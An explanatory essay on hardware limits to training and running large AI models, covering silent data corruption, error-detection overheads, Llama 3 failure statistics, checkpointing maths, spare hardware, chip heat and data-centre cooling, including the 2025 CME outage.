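In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent errors. They paired each with a healthy server and trained the same model on both, with the same data in the same order. Their compiler fixed the order of every operation, so healthy servers produced identical results, bit for bit, and any difference within a pair had to come from the fault.

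The researchers first compared the results inside each layer and replaced wrong values with the right ones before errors could build up. Three of the 15 servers made no errors in this test. The worst server got nearly 3% of the values wrong in one type of calculation. The errors came in bursts, and some values were wrong by a factor of more than a hundred.

The effect on the gradients was much smaller. Ma and colleagues reset each faulty server's weights to the correct ones after every step and measured the error in its gradient. The largest error on any server was 5.1% of the true gradient's length, and on 12 of the 15 servers the error stayed below 2%.

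They then let the errors accumulate. The faulty servers all had loss curves that looked the same as the healthy server's, but their weights drifted steadily away from the correct ones. One server made no errors for 450 steps and then drifted quickly too. Servers that made few errors drifted about as fast as those that made many, which suggests that the errors only start the drift. Training is sensitive to small disturbances, and even a slight one leads it towards a different set of weights.

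Different weights don't necessarily make a model worse. Ma and colleagues also trained a finished model, Mistral-7B, further on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's. Changing the order of the training data on the healthy server altered the model's answers at least as much as training on those faulty servers did.

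But one faulty server's model answered none of the reading questions in a set called CosmosQA correctly, while the healthy server's model got 91% right. That model's loss had shot up just before training ended. Models on other servers had similar spikes earlier in training and recovered.

These tests were harsher than real training because each model ran entirely on a faulty server, with no healthy machines to dilute the errors. But they were also milder because they were short, and the extra measurements slowed the servers down, which made some of the faults rarer.

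### Which errors fade and which persist

Researchers can't choose where a real server fails, so several groups have put errors into healthy ones. Tyagi and colleagues, several of whom work at Nvidia, simulated defects in the circuit design of the company's H100 GPU and recorded the wrong outputs. They then inserted the errors that the chip's own protections had missed into 7,664 complete training runs of small GPT-2 models, each with one faulty GPU out of 16.

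A run counted as unharmed if the finished model predicted text within 1% as well as one from a fault-free run. For the smaller of the two models, the outcome depended heavily on the number format:

| Number format | Unharmed | Finished but worse or better by over 1% | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits, 5 for the exponent) | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 (16 bits, 8 for the exponent) | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
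| FP8 (8 bits) | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Training runs in FP8 crash most often, but they almost never produce a model with unnoticed damage. For a company that keeps checkpoints, a crash is usually better than hidden damage because someone will notice the crash.

Faults in up to one training step in a hundred made no measurable difference to how well the models predicted text, but damage appeared when about one step in twenty had a fault. When FP16 runs had a fault in every step, the typical model was still almost as good as a fault-free one, but in the worst 5% of runs, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was at least 192, compared with a normal value of 28.5.

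Altenbernd and colleagues flipped individual bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications, using models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Only flips in the exponent had a noticeable effect. Flipping one damaging exponent bit in every training step raised the loss from 4.30 to 7.38. Flipping it every ten steps raised the loss to 4.77, and every hundred steps to 4.33. With one flip every thousand steps, the loss stayed at 4.30.

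How long an error lasts also depends on where it occurs. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the final gradients of the weights mostly faded, because the system averages those gradients over all GPUs and smooths them over time. Errors in the forward pass, or in the gradients that one layer passes back to the next, did far more damage because they spread through the faulty GPU's calculation before any averaging took place.

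In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested errors in individual parts of the model, including attention, which relates words to one another. Attention computes a query, a key and a value for each word, compares queries with keys to decide how much weight each word gets, and combines the values using those weights. They corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time in 1% of the training steps. Errors in the values made the loss jump, but later steps repaired most of the damage. Errors in the queries and keys barely changed the loss when they occurred, but left it furthest from where it should have been at the end of training.

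The forward-pass errors with the most lasting effect were among the hardest to see in the loss, so anyone who relies on the loss to spot trouble could miss them. Altenbernd and colleagues saw little lasting harm from errors in the forward pass, perhaps because they disturbed far fewer numbers at once. Errors were also hard to see in the loss when Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of the values in a training run by 10%. The loss at first differed by less than 5%, and the difference became even harder to see as training went on.

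Weights can therefore drift a long way while the loss looks normal. Studies have reached different conclusions about how much this matters. Ma and colleagues mostly found models that were different but just as good. Tyagi and colleagues tested some of their larger models on two sets of language questions, and even models with a nearly normal loss scored measurably worse than fault-free ones. The faults in Tyagi's study lasted much longer than those in Ma's, which may explain the difference, but Tyagi's models were tiny by current standards. A company should at least test a finished model on real tasks before trusting the loss curve.

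### A vote among unreliable parts

In lectures at the California Institute of Technology in 1952, published as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable machine when every part sometimes fails. His theoretical answer, as summarised in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* (Leverentz and Thomas, 2018), was that enough redundancy can bring the chance of an error as close to zero as you like.

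The simplest form of redundancy is a three-way vote. Three chips do the same calculation, and the system accepts the answer that at least two of them give. Suppose each chip is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The vote can fail in two ways:

- Exactly two chips are wrong. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is 3p²(1 − p).
- All three are wrong, with probability p³.

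These add up to 3p² − 2p³. If p is one in a thousand, the vote fails about three times in a million, about 333 times less often than a single chip. A second round of voting, with nine chips in three groups of three, reduces this to about three in a hundred billion.

A majority vote among three chips that err independently reduces errors only if each chip is wrong less than half the time. If each chip is wrong exactly half the time, the vote is also wrong half the time. If each chip is wrong 60% of the time, the vote is wrong 65% of the time.

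The circuit that counts the votes can fail too. If it fails once in a thousand times, the result will be wrong about that often, however good the three chips are. Von Neumann addressed this by carrying each signal on a bundle of wires and pushing the bundle back toward its majority value at every stage, so that no single part determined the result. Gács (1986) adds that stored information also decays, so a machine has to keep correcting it throughout the calculation.

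Meta's figure of one in a thousand is the share of devices that are defective, and a defective device still calculates correctly most of the time. For a cluster of 100,000 chips in groups of three, the formula gives about a one in ten chance that at least one group contains two defective chips. Even then, both would have to make the same error in the same calculation to outvote the third chip. If they gave different wrong answers, no two chips would agree, and the system could detect the error.

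All this depends on the chips failing independently. If all three shared a design error or a compiler bug, they would give the same wrong answer and voting would not catch it. Ageing defects are closer to the independent failures von Neumann assumed, since each develops in its own chip. Zheng and colleagues consider it unlikely that several GPUs would fail in the same way at once, but keep known good machines in case it happens.

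### Cheaper ways to catch a bad chip

Most of this protection is possible with less than triple the hardware. Two copies of a calculation are enough to reveal an error, and the system can then repeat the calculation to find out which result was right. It can also check only some of the work, because a bad chip usually makes more than one error. Meta describes a scheme in which spare machines repeat randomly chosen steps and training stops if the results differ.

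Stress tests are the traditional way to find faulty chips. Meta tests its entire fleet every 45 to 60 days during maintenance, and a second tool runs very short tests alongside normal work. But a test can find a fault only if its data and conditions happen to trigger it. At ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues found that standard stress tests missed over 60% of defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's diagnostics on eight faulty machines that had already passed an initial screening, and the diagnostics caught only two.

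A checksum tests the real calculation instead. If a chip multiplies two matrices, A and B, to get C, the row sums of C should equal A multiplied by the row sums of B. For matrices with n rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about n³ steps and the check only about n², so the check adds relatively little computation when the matrices are large. But with 16-bit numbers, rounding means the two results rarely match exactly, even on a working chip, and Ma and colleagues could not get checksums to detect the errors reliably.

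Lei and colleagues made checksums work by adding up the more precise 32-bit numbers that GPUs use internally. In their tests, errors had to be about 10,000 times larger for 16-bit checksums to detect them as reliably. To save memory, GPUs often discard results from the forward pass and recalculate them in the backward pass. The team's system, AEGIS, also compares these two versions, and it confirms suspicious results while the GPU would otherwise be idle. It found 13 faulty GPUs, and as ByteDance removed them, incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to 5 in the second. Other checks found only one faulty GPU that AEGIS had missed.

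Altenbernd and colleagues' method detects sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates and repeats the step when one occurs. In a stress test with a fault about every hundred steps, after 10,000 steps unprotected models had lost the equivalent of 3,000 to 4,000 steps of progress. Models with the detector ended up as good as those trained without faults. But the researchers switched the fault off during the repeated step, whereas a defective chip might make the same error again.

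| Defence | Extra computing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way vote on everything | 200% | Errors that all three chips share |
| AEGIS (Lei and colleagues) | 0.86% | Checks only some of the calculations |
| Repeating steps after a jump (Altenbernd and colleagues) | about 1% | Errors too small to cause a jump |
| Calculating queries and keys twice, plus two lighter checks (Xia and colleagues) | 1.65% to 6.76% | A fault that gives the same wrong answer twice |
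| Replaying the job on matched groups of GPUs (Zheng and colleagues) | under 4% | Starts only after someone notices a problem |

The percentages come from different models and machines, so small differences between them mean little. For example, Xia and colleagues measured an overhead of 11% to 12% when they ran their own version of the jump detector. But all of these methods add far less overhead than a vote.

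### What silent errors would cost a self-improving system

The company in the opening example needs twelve months for its first doubling of efficiency, so a 0.86% overhead would set it back about four and a half days. An overhead of 6.76%, the highest among the low-overhead defences, would set it back about five weeks. Three-way voting would undo more than one and a half doublings, or well over a year of work. A sensible company would use the low-overhead defences and accept that a few errors get through.

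Larger clusters lose more of their time to recovery, though, because errors occur more often. At the rate that Lei and colleagues measured, a training run on a million GPUs would have a silent error about every two hours. Zheng and colleagues can restart a job within an hour of a fault. That delay would matter little if faults occurred once a week, but with one every two hours, the cluster would be idle up to half the time. A company running a cluster that large would have to repeat individual steps automatically, which takes seconds, and remove bad chips without stopping the run. If it could do both, silent errors would still slow training only slightly.

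Comparing old and new models, which keeps other hidden errors in check, should also catch silent miscalculations serious enough to send the whole process off course. When the company trains the next model from scratch, it also discards most of the old model's weights, along with the drift in them.

Errors could still pass from one generation of AI to the next. An AI researcher might run an experiment on a faulty GPU, see a good idea fail and drop it. Or a damaged model might write flawed training data for its successor. Repeating important experiments on different machines would catch many such errors, and researchers often repeat experiments anyway to rule out luck. The tests that compare old and new models matter most, and they need far less computing than training does, so even a three-way vote would be practical for them.

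The evidence so far covers only one generation of models. Ma, Tyagi, Altenbernd, Xia and their colleagues measured how errors affected individual models, but none of them used a damaged model to help build another.

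## The Llama 3 training run and the cost of broken hardware

Most hardware faults are easier to notice than silent errors because they stop the training run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) contains the best public record of such stops. It describes how Meta trained a language model with 405 billion weights on up to 16,384 GPUs. In 54 days the run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for example to update software. The other 419 were unexpected, including the six from silent data corruption.

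### What stopped the run

| Cause | Unexpected interruptions |
|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 |
| Main memory of a GPU | 72 |
| Software bug | 54 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 |
| Small, fast memory inside a GPU | 19 |
| GPU system processor, which manages the GPU | 17 |
| Everything else | 42 |

Meta's paper attributes 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs. That is 35.3%, but the paper gives 30.1%, a figure the news site Data Center Dynamics repeated. The counts are safer to use because they add up to 419, while the percentages add up to only about 95%. By count, GPUs and their memory caused 268 interruptions, or 64% of the total, rather than the 58.7% Meta reports.

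Each GPU was quite reliable. The run was unexpectedly interrupted about every three hours, which is one interruption per GPU every 51,000 hours, or nearly six years, even counting those caused by software bugs. But the GPUs exchange gradients at every step, so when one fails, thousands of others have to wait.

Meta still spent over 90% of the time on useful training. Even if interruptions took up the other 10%, each one took only about 17 minutes on average. Software restarted the job almost every time, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times. For the self-improving company in the opening example, losing 10% of its time would stretch the first doubling from 12 months to a little over 13.

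### How often to save a checkpoint

The run survived its failures because Meta saved checkpoints, which are copies from which training can restart. A checkpoint holds each weight and two running averages per weight that the software uses to smooth its updates. At four bytes per number, a Llama 3 checkpoint is 4,860 gigabytes. Meta's storage could write about 2,000 gigabytes per second, so saving a checkpoint would take about 2.4 seconds.

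Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work a company has to repeat after each failure, but it also takes up more time. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* calculates how often to save. Let c be the time needed to save a checkpoint, t the training time between checkpoints, g the number of GPUs, and λ the failure rate per GPU, which Epoch AI takes to be one failure per 50,000 hours.

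1. Saving takes time c for every stretch t of training, so it costs c/t.
2. The whole cluster has gλ failures per hour.
3. A failure is equally likely at any moment between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys half a stretch of work, t/2. The repeated work therefore costs gλt/2.
4. The total time lost, as a share of useful training time, is L = c/t + gλt/2.

As t gets longer, c/t falls and gλt/2 rises. The loss is smallest where its derivative, −c/t² + gλ/2, equals zero, which gives t = √(2c/gλ). (Epoch AI noticed afterwards that Young had published an equivalent formula in 1974.)

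At the best interval between saves, saving and repeated work take equal amounts of time, and together they take up a fraction √(2cgλ) of the run. That fraction grows with the square root of the number of GPUs, so a cluster a hundred times larger loses ten times as large a share of its time.

| | Llama 3 | A million GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between failures | 3 hours | 3 minutes |
| Best time between checkpoints | about 4 minutes | 30 seconds |
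| Cost of saving checkpoints | 1.05% | 8.3% |
| Cost of repeating lost work | 1.05% | 8.3% |
| Total loss | 2.1% | 17% |

A loss of 17% means about ten extra minutes for every hour of training. The calculation for a million GPUs uses Llama 3's checkpoint time of about 2.5 seconds, but a company with that many GPUs would probably train a larger model and buy faster storage.

### Seventy million GPUs, or far fewer

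Epoch AI estimates that cluster size reaches its limit when failures occur as fast as the cluster can save checkpoints. If saving a checkpoint takes 2.5 seconds, the limit is about 70 million GPUs. If each GPU instead copies its share of the checkpoint into the memory of four other GPUs, saving takes 0.32 seconds and the limit rises to about 560 million. If the model also grows with the cluster, the estimate rises to at least 94 billion, far more GPUs than anyone could build soon.

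Training would slow down at these limits rather than stop abruptly. The simple formula becomes inaccurate when several failures occur between two checkpoints, so Epoch AI also gives a more exact one. It implies that a training run at the limit of 70 million GPUs takes about 2.7 times as long as it would on chips that never fail.

But both formulas leave out the time it takes to restart training. Epoch AI estimates separately that loading a checkpoint onto all of Llama 3's GPUs takes about five minutes. If recovery takes time r, it adds gλr to the loss, which for Llama 3 is another 2.7%. On a million GPUs, recovery would add 100 minutes for every hour of training, and the next failure would usually come before the cluster had recovered from the last one. At 600,000 GPUs, less than a hundredth of Epoch AI's lower limit, failures would arrive every five minutes on average, as fast as the cluster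 could recover from them.

GPUs could load a checkpoint much faster from one another's memory than from storage, but loading is only part of a restart. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* reports that a restart on 98,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes, even after Meta's engineers had done a lot of work to shorten it. Reconnecting the GPUs took about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs. The first training step after a restart could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. The engineers expect a failure every 18 minutes on a cluster this size, so with ten-minute restarts, only eight of every 18 minutes, or 44%, would go to training. For a self-improving company, that would undo more than one doubling in efficiency.

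Their solution is to divide the cluster into 12 groups, each with a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its group restarts while the other 11 continue training. The returning group copies the weights from a healthy group and contributes a gradient of zero to the current step. The shared update then gives it the same weights as the other groups, which hardly have to wait for it.

The engineers calculate that the whole cluster would then stop for three minutes per failure and run with 11 groups for another seven minutes, so 80% of the time would be effective. In their one full-scale test, the stalls totaled nearly five minutes, which would reduce the effective time to about 72%. They traced a minute and a half of the stalls to a software bug and a feature that smooths power use, and expect to avoid both delays in future. Tests on 256 GPUs suggest that removing and returning groups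 does no lasting harm to the model.

Recovery time limits the size of a single training run much more than it limits research as a whole. Epoch AI expects a failure every three minutes in a single training job on a million GPUs, so even a three-minute stall would be too long. But the company could train on 100,000 GPUs and use the rest for AI researchers and small experiments, where a fault stops only the job it hits.

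### Failure rates in other clusters

Epoch AI's figure of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours comes from a single training run, and other reported rates differ a lot. *TrainMover* (2024) quotes a Meta figure of one failure every 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a South Korean cluster of 504 B200s, a newer Nvidia GPU. Meta had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on about 32,000 GPUs. The table converts these figures to the same unit, assuming eight GPUs per server.

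| Cluster | GPU-hours per failure |
|---|---|
| Meta, jobs on 1,024 GPUs (*TrainMover*) | 8,000 |
| Meta, estimate for 100,000 GPUs | 30,000 |
| 504 GPUs (Lablup) | 39,000 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 51,000 |
| Meta, job on about 32,000 GPUs | 83,000 |

These reports don't all count the same events, so the chips' actual failure rates may differ less than the reported ones. This uncertainty affects the estimate of recovery loss more than the estimate of checkpoint loss. Recovery loss grows in proportion to the failure rate, while checkpoint loss grows with its square root, so a failure rate six times higher makes recovery loss six times larger but checkpoint loss only about two and a half times larger.

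Engineers can reduce failure rates. Meta quickly removed misbehaving GPUs from its 32,000-GPU job, and faulty GPU calculations fell from the most common cause of interruptions to the fourth. That job lost only 3% to 5% of its time. But Meta's estimated failure rate per GPU for 100,000 GPUs is nearly three times as high, and its engineers don't explain the difference. A low failure rate on one cluster may therefore not hold on a larger one.

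The formula also ignores faults that slow a GPU down without stopping it. A single slow GPU can hold up thousands of others, and it may not report any error. Operators of the Korean cluster noticed some slow servers only by comparing the speeds of different training sessions. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job. When faults recur on the same few servers, operators can prevent many failures by removing those servers.

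Copies in GPU memory are safe only if they don't fail together with the original. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, describe failures of several machines at once as extremely rare. But a broken network switch can cut off 32 machines, so it matters where the copies are. Their system also sometimes removes a whole group of machines when it can't tell which one is faulty, so it keeps each backup outside any group it might remove along with the original.

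ByteDance's system saves a checkpoint at every step, which adds less than 0.9% overhead because it uses moments when the network is idle. It also keeps spare machines switched on with their software already installed. On a three-month job with 9,600 GPUs, up to 97% of the time went to useful training, even though engineers kept changing the code during the run. This suggests that a company can lose little training time at this scale.

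### How many spares a cluster needs

Epoch AI assumes that a spare server is always ready. It calculates that a cluster of a million GPUs needs 480 spare servers, or about 0.4% of its capacity, if replacing a failed server takes a day. ByteDance's system keeps four spare machines for a job on 1,024, which is a similar share.

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher number. The researchers used two and a half years of error logs from Delta, a computing system at the University of Illinois, to simulate a month-long training job. The job needed 5% spare capacity if recovery took 5 minutes and 20% if it took 40 minutes.

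Those estimates are probably too high for a well-run training cluster, because Cui and colleagues assume that every logged GPU error interrupts a server. That gives one failure per 67 server-hours, compared with one per 6,300 during the Llama 3 run. Leaving out the worst GPUs changed their figure to one per 190. Even if the company needed 20% more hardware, that would be only about a quarter of a doubling.

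Small clusters need a larger share of spares because a few servers are a large part of the total. Lablup's cluster had three spares for 60 training servers. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a paper on an open language model, reports four spares for 60 servers and hardware trouble almost every week.

### Who replaces the broken parts

Spare servers help only if someone keeps restocking them. Epoch AI expects 20 server failures per hour on a million GPUs. If every failure were permanent, the 480 spares would be gone in a day.

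*AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) describes how large clusters normally handle repairs. Software tests a failed server and tries to fix it. If that doesn't work, a technician takes over. The paper's example times are 30 minutes for an automatic repair and three days for a manual one, and either kind can fail. Operators may permanently retire a server that keeps breaking down. If a job runs out of both working servers and spares, it has to wait for repairs.

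A self-improving system without robots or cooperating people could restart programs, reset GPUs, reboot servers and work around broken ones. But it could not install new parts, so its stock of working hardware would shrink.

The speed of the loss depends on how many faults need a new part, and the published logs don't count these separately. Lablup's log contains ten failures with Nvidia error codes, and the recommended first response was always something software could do:

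- **Restart the program:** two contained memory errors.
- **Reset the GPU:** five faults in the links between GPUs and one in a GPU system processor.
- **Reboot the server:** two GPUs that had lost their connection to the server.

These measures don't always work. On the same cluster, automatic retries restarted training in only four of 12 cases. In 19 large jobs at ByteDance, retrying resolved 23% of failures and removing a machine resolved 33%, although some of the removed machines may have needed only a reboot or further tests.

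On Delta, six of 848 GPUs had serious memory errors in 855 days, and Cui and colleagues think staff probably replaced them. That is about 0.3% of GPUs per year, which is a rough lower estimate of the replacement rate because it covers only one type of fault.

The Llama 3 fault counts give an upper estimate of hardware losses. If each of the 268 GPU faults had destroyed a different GPU, Meta would have lost GPUs at a rate of 11% per year. If each of those faults and the 21 faults in other server parts had disabled a whole server with eight GPUs, Meta would have lost servers at a rate of 95 per year for every 100 in use.

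| Assumption | Hardware left after a year | Time until half is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Every GPU or server fault disables a whole server | 39% | 9 months |
| Every GPU fault disables one GPU | 90% | 6 years |
| One GPU or server fault in ten disables a whole server | 91% | 7 years |
| One GPU fault in ten disables one GPU | 99% | 63 years |

The "one in ten" figure is only an illustration. The nine-month estimate is far too pessimistic because it counts every fault that a reset could fix as the end of a server, and the 63-year estimate is too optimistic because it leaves out chip wear.

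Such losses would delay the accelerating company in the opening example, whose doublings in theory all fit into four years of work by its original stock of chips. If 11% of the remaining chips fail each year, the stock can do about nine years' worth of work before it is gone (1 divided by 0.11). The company would therefore still accelerate, but it would need a little over five years instead of four.

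In the nine-month case, the chips could do only about one year's worth of work in total. That is enough for the first doubling but not the second, so hardware loss would stop progress before the second doubling. For this company, the threshold at which hardware loss limits progress is 25% per year.

A company that makes steady progress is more vulnerable, because each doubling takes another year of work. At a loss of 11% per year, it would stop improving after about nine doublings, at roughly 500 times its original efficiency.

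These estimates assume that the equipment the servers share keeps working. Network switches and cables caused 35 of the interruptions to Llama 3's training run, and failed ones would cut off working servers if nobody replaced them. Cooling and power equipment need maintenance too. An unattended data centre could therefore shut down while most of its GPUs still work.

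## Heat in chips and data centres

A chip turns practically all the electricity it draws into heat, so when a data centre's cooling fails, its GPUs have to stop even if they all still work. Around 2004, the difficulty of removing heat from a chip the size of a postage stamp ended decades of rapid growth in processor speeds. Removing heat from a whole building is easier, but a single cooling fault can stop thousands of machines at once.

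### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A chip's transistors are tiny switches. To turn one on, the chip fills it with electric charge, and to turn it off, the chip lets the charge drain away. The amount of charge is C × V, where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, or how much charge the switch and its wiring hold per volt. The power supply delivers this charge at voltage V, so one on-off cycle uses an energy of C × V × V, all of which ends up as heat. At f cycles per second, the power is

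P = CV²f

The chip's clock, a signal that keeps all the circuits in step, sets the highest possible f.

For about thirty years, engineers could raise the clock speed without making chips hotter by following a method that Robert Dennard worked out at IBM in the 1970s. In each generation, according to KubeDojo's *The Multicore Wall*, they made transistors 30% smaller in each direction and lowered the voltage by 30% to keep the electric field inside them constant. The table shows what one such step does, and what happens if the voltage can't fall.

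| After one 30% shrink | Dennard scaling | Voltage fixed, faster clock | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance of a transistor | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage | × 0.7 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Clock speed | × 1.43 | × 1.43 | × 1 |
| Heat from a transistor | × 0.49 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Area of a transistor | × 0.49 | × 0.49 | × 0.49 |
| Heat per square millimetre | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

With Dennard scaling, each transistor gives off half as much heat in half the space as in the previous generation, so heat per square millimetre stays the same. If the voltage is fixed, heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation, and it still rises by 40% if the clock speed stays the same.

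The voltage stopped falling because a transistor needs a minimum voltage to switch, called its threshold. Designers can lower the threshold, but then the transistor no longer turns off completely, and the leakage current grows about tenfold for every tenth of a volt the threshold drops. Current also leaks through thin layers. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall*, the most critical parts of a transistor had by then shrunk to five or six layers of atoms, and both current and heat escaped even when it was off. Bernard Meyerson, chief technologist of IBM's chip division, said that classical scaling was dead.

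Intel doubled the clock speed of its processors in under two years, reaching 3.06 GHz (3.06 billion cycles per second) in November 2002, according to the hardware site AnandTech. In May 2004 it cancelled two processors in development, Tejas and Jayhawk. Reports that October said it had also dropped a planned 4 GHz Pentium, when its fastest chip ran at 3.6 GHz, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (2004). An online course text, *Dennard scaling*, says that this scaling began to fail with that generation of chips and really broke down in about 2006. If clock speeds had kept doubling every two years from 2002, processors would now run at about 12,000 GHz, but the fastest desktop chips reach about 6 GHz.

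Intel put two slower processors, or cores, on one chip instead. Lowering both the voltage and the clock speed by 15% cuts a core's heat by nearly 40%, because heat is proportional to the clock speed and to the square of the voltage. Two such cores do 1.7 times as many calculations as the original and produce 1.23 times the heat. GPUs use the same approach with many more cores. Nvidia's H100, one of the most widely used AI chips, runs at about 2 GHz, a lower clock speed than that of a Pentium from 2002.

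### More copies or faster thinking

The extra cores help only if a program can split its work between them. A reader commenting on The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) recalls that programmers made little effort to do this in the early 2000s. AI runs well on such chips because its matrix multiplications split into many independent sums.

But a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A company with twice as many GPUs can run twice as many AI researchers, but none of them will necessarily think any faster. Solomonoff's argument for infinite computing speed after four years assumed they would think faster, but since 2004 chips have improved mostly by doing more calculations at once.

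Suppose a tenth of the work in the opening example must be done one step at a time, and this share stays the same as the work grows by half with each doubling. More copies speed up only the other nine tenths.

| Months for each doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies can share all the work | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| A tenth has to happen in sequence | 12 | 9.9 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 9.5 |

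Progress still speeds up at first, but the fifth doubling takes longer than the fourth, and later ones take longer still. The share of one tenth is only an illustration, and nobody knows the true figure. The calculation also assumes that the company uses all its gains to run more copies. A model that needs half as much arithmetic per token can usually produce tokens faster too. If each doubling of efficiency doubled the thinking speed instead of the number of copies, the first row would apply again.

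Better cooling would not make an AI think much faster. Near its limit, a chip needs a higher voltage to run at a higher clock speed, and raising both by 10% produces a third more heat. If voltage and clock speed rise by the same percentage, a cooling system that removes twice as much heat allows a clock speed only 26% higher.

An AI model could still run faster without a higher clock speed if the chip needed fewer cycles per token. A 2 GHz chip that produces 100 tokens per second goes through 20 million cycles for each token, and it spends much of that time fetching the model's weights from memory. Faster memory, smaller models and specialised chips can all reduce the wait. Nvidia now offers racks of chips from Groq, which designs hardware to generate tokens quickly, to run beside its own GPUs. Loosemore and Goertzel's thousandfold speed-up over the brain also remains arithmetically possible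 even though clock speeds have stopped rising, because a 2 GHz chip completes two million cycles in the millisecond between one neuron signal and the next.

### From the chip to the outside air

An AI data centre holds its GPUs in racks, metal cabinets about the size of a large refrigerator. Racks with Nvidia's Blackwell chips draw up to about 120 kilowatts each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* (2025). The successor, Vera Rubin NVL72, is in full production and has 72 GPUs per rack. The server maker Supermicro sizes the cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack in its *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, which is about the power of one electric kettle for each GPU.

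Water carries most of this heat away. Warming a litre of water by 1 °C takes about 4.19 kilojoules, so a litre that warms by 10 °C as it passes through a rack removes 41.9 kilojoules. A 120-kilowatt rack produces 120 kilojoules of heat every second, so removing all of it this way would take about 2.9 litres of water per second. A cubic metre of air that warms by 10 °C removes only about 12 kilojoules.

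| Rack | Power | Water needed | Air needed instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 120 kW | 2.9 litres per second | 10 m³ per second |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 227 kW | 5.4 litres per second | 19 m³ per second |
| Kyber, planned for 2027 | 600 kW | 14.3 litres per second | 50 m³ per second |

Fans can't push 19 cubic metres of air through a cabinet every second, but an ordinary pump can manage five litres of water. (The 600 kilowatts for Kyber are what Nvidia announced in 2025. Lockwood, who documents computing hardware on a personal website, notes that the company showed a redesigned Kyber rack in 2026 without repeating the figure.)

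The heat then passes through several stages:

1. Metal plates pressed against the chips transfer it to the coolant.
2. A heat exchanger passes it from the rack's coolant to the building's own water circuit.
3. A chiller, which works like a refrigerator, moves it from the cool water to a warmer circuit.
4. A cooling tower releases it into the outside air, usually by evaporating some of the water.

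The chiller uses the most electricity of any part of the cooling system. The personal site manishklach estimates that it uses 0.3 to 0.5 kilowatts for each kilowatt of heat it removes. Fifty racks of Blackwell Ultra chips give off about 7 megawatts, so their chillers would need another 2 to 3.5 megawatts. These racks need coolant at 30 to 35 °C, while Vera Rubin accepts 45 °C. Outside air is almost always cooler than 45 °C, so radiators or cooling towers can remove much of the heat without a chiller. Patria.cz's *Vedra testují digitální infrastrukturu*, a Czech summary of reporting by CNBC, says that each extra degree can cut the energy cost of cooling by about 4%. At that rate, a ten-degree increase would save about a third.

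If cooling can't keep up, a chip throttles: as its sensors show it nearing the safe temperature limit, it lowers its clock speed and voltage. Lowering both by 10% cuts the heat from switching by 27%, so a small slowdown is often enough. When Meta trained Llama 3, mild throttling made the training speed vary by 1% to 2% over the day, because the GPUs ran slightly slower in the midday warmth. But a single GPU that throttles badly can slow the whole training run.

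Throttling can't make up for a complete loss of cooling. If a 120-kilowatt rack and its pipes held 50 litres of water that couldn't release its heat, the water would warm by about 34 °C in a minute. Servers have to switch themselves off before the heat damages them.

### A cold-weather mistake in Illinois

On 27 November 2025, Thanksgiving Day, a cooling failure stopped trading at CME Group, one of the world's largest futures and options exchanges. CME's main computers are in a data centre owned by CyrusOne in Aurora, near Chicago. *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reports that customers traded an average of 26 million contracts a day on the exchange in October.

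The building never lost power, but people familiar with the matter told Doherty and colleagues that it was more than 38 °C inside, despite freezing weather outside. Staff and contractors had prepared the cooling towers for the cold the day before the outage. In a statement quoted in Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), CyrusOne said that these workers had not followed the standard procedure for draining the towers, and that this overloaded the cooling system. CME added that the first repair attempts made things worse and caused several chillers to fail.

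The facility was also about twenty years old and had not automated critical functions, according to Bloomberg's account of the confidential investigation, carried by the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2025). Automatic controls might have corrected the mistake or at least limited it.

Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) reports that CyrusOne first told clients about a problem at 4:19 a.m. Chicago time. CME announced the halt more than 16 hours later, at 8:41 p.m. It had a backup site near New York, but decided to wait because it expected a short outage based on the information it had, and moving would have been complicated. The halt lasted over ten hours and stopped trading in oil, gold, government bonds and much else from Tokyo to London.

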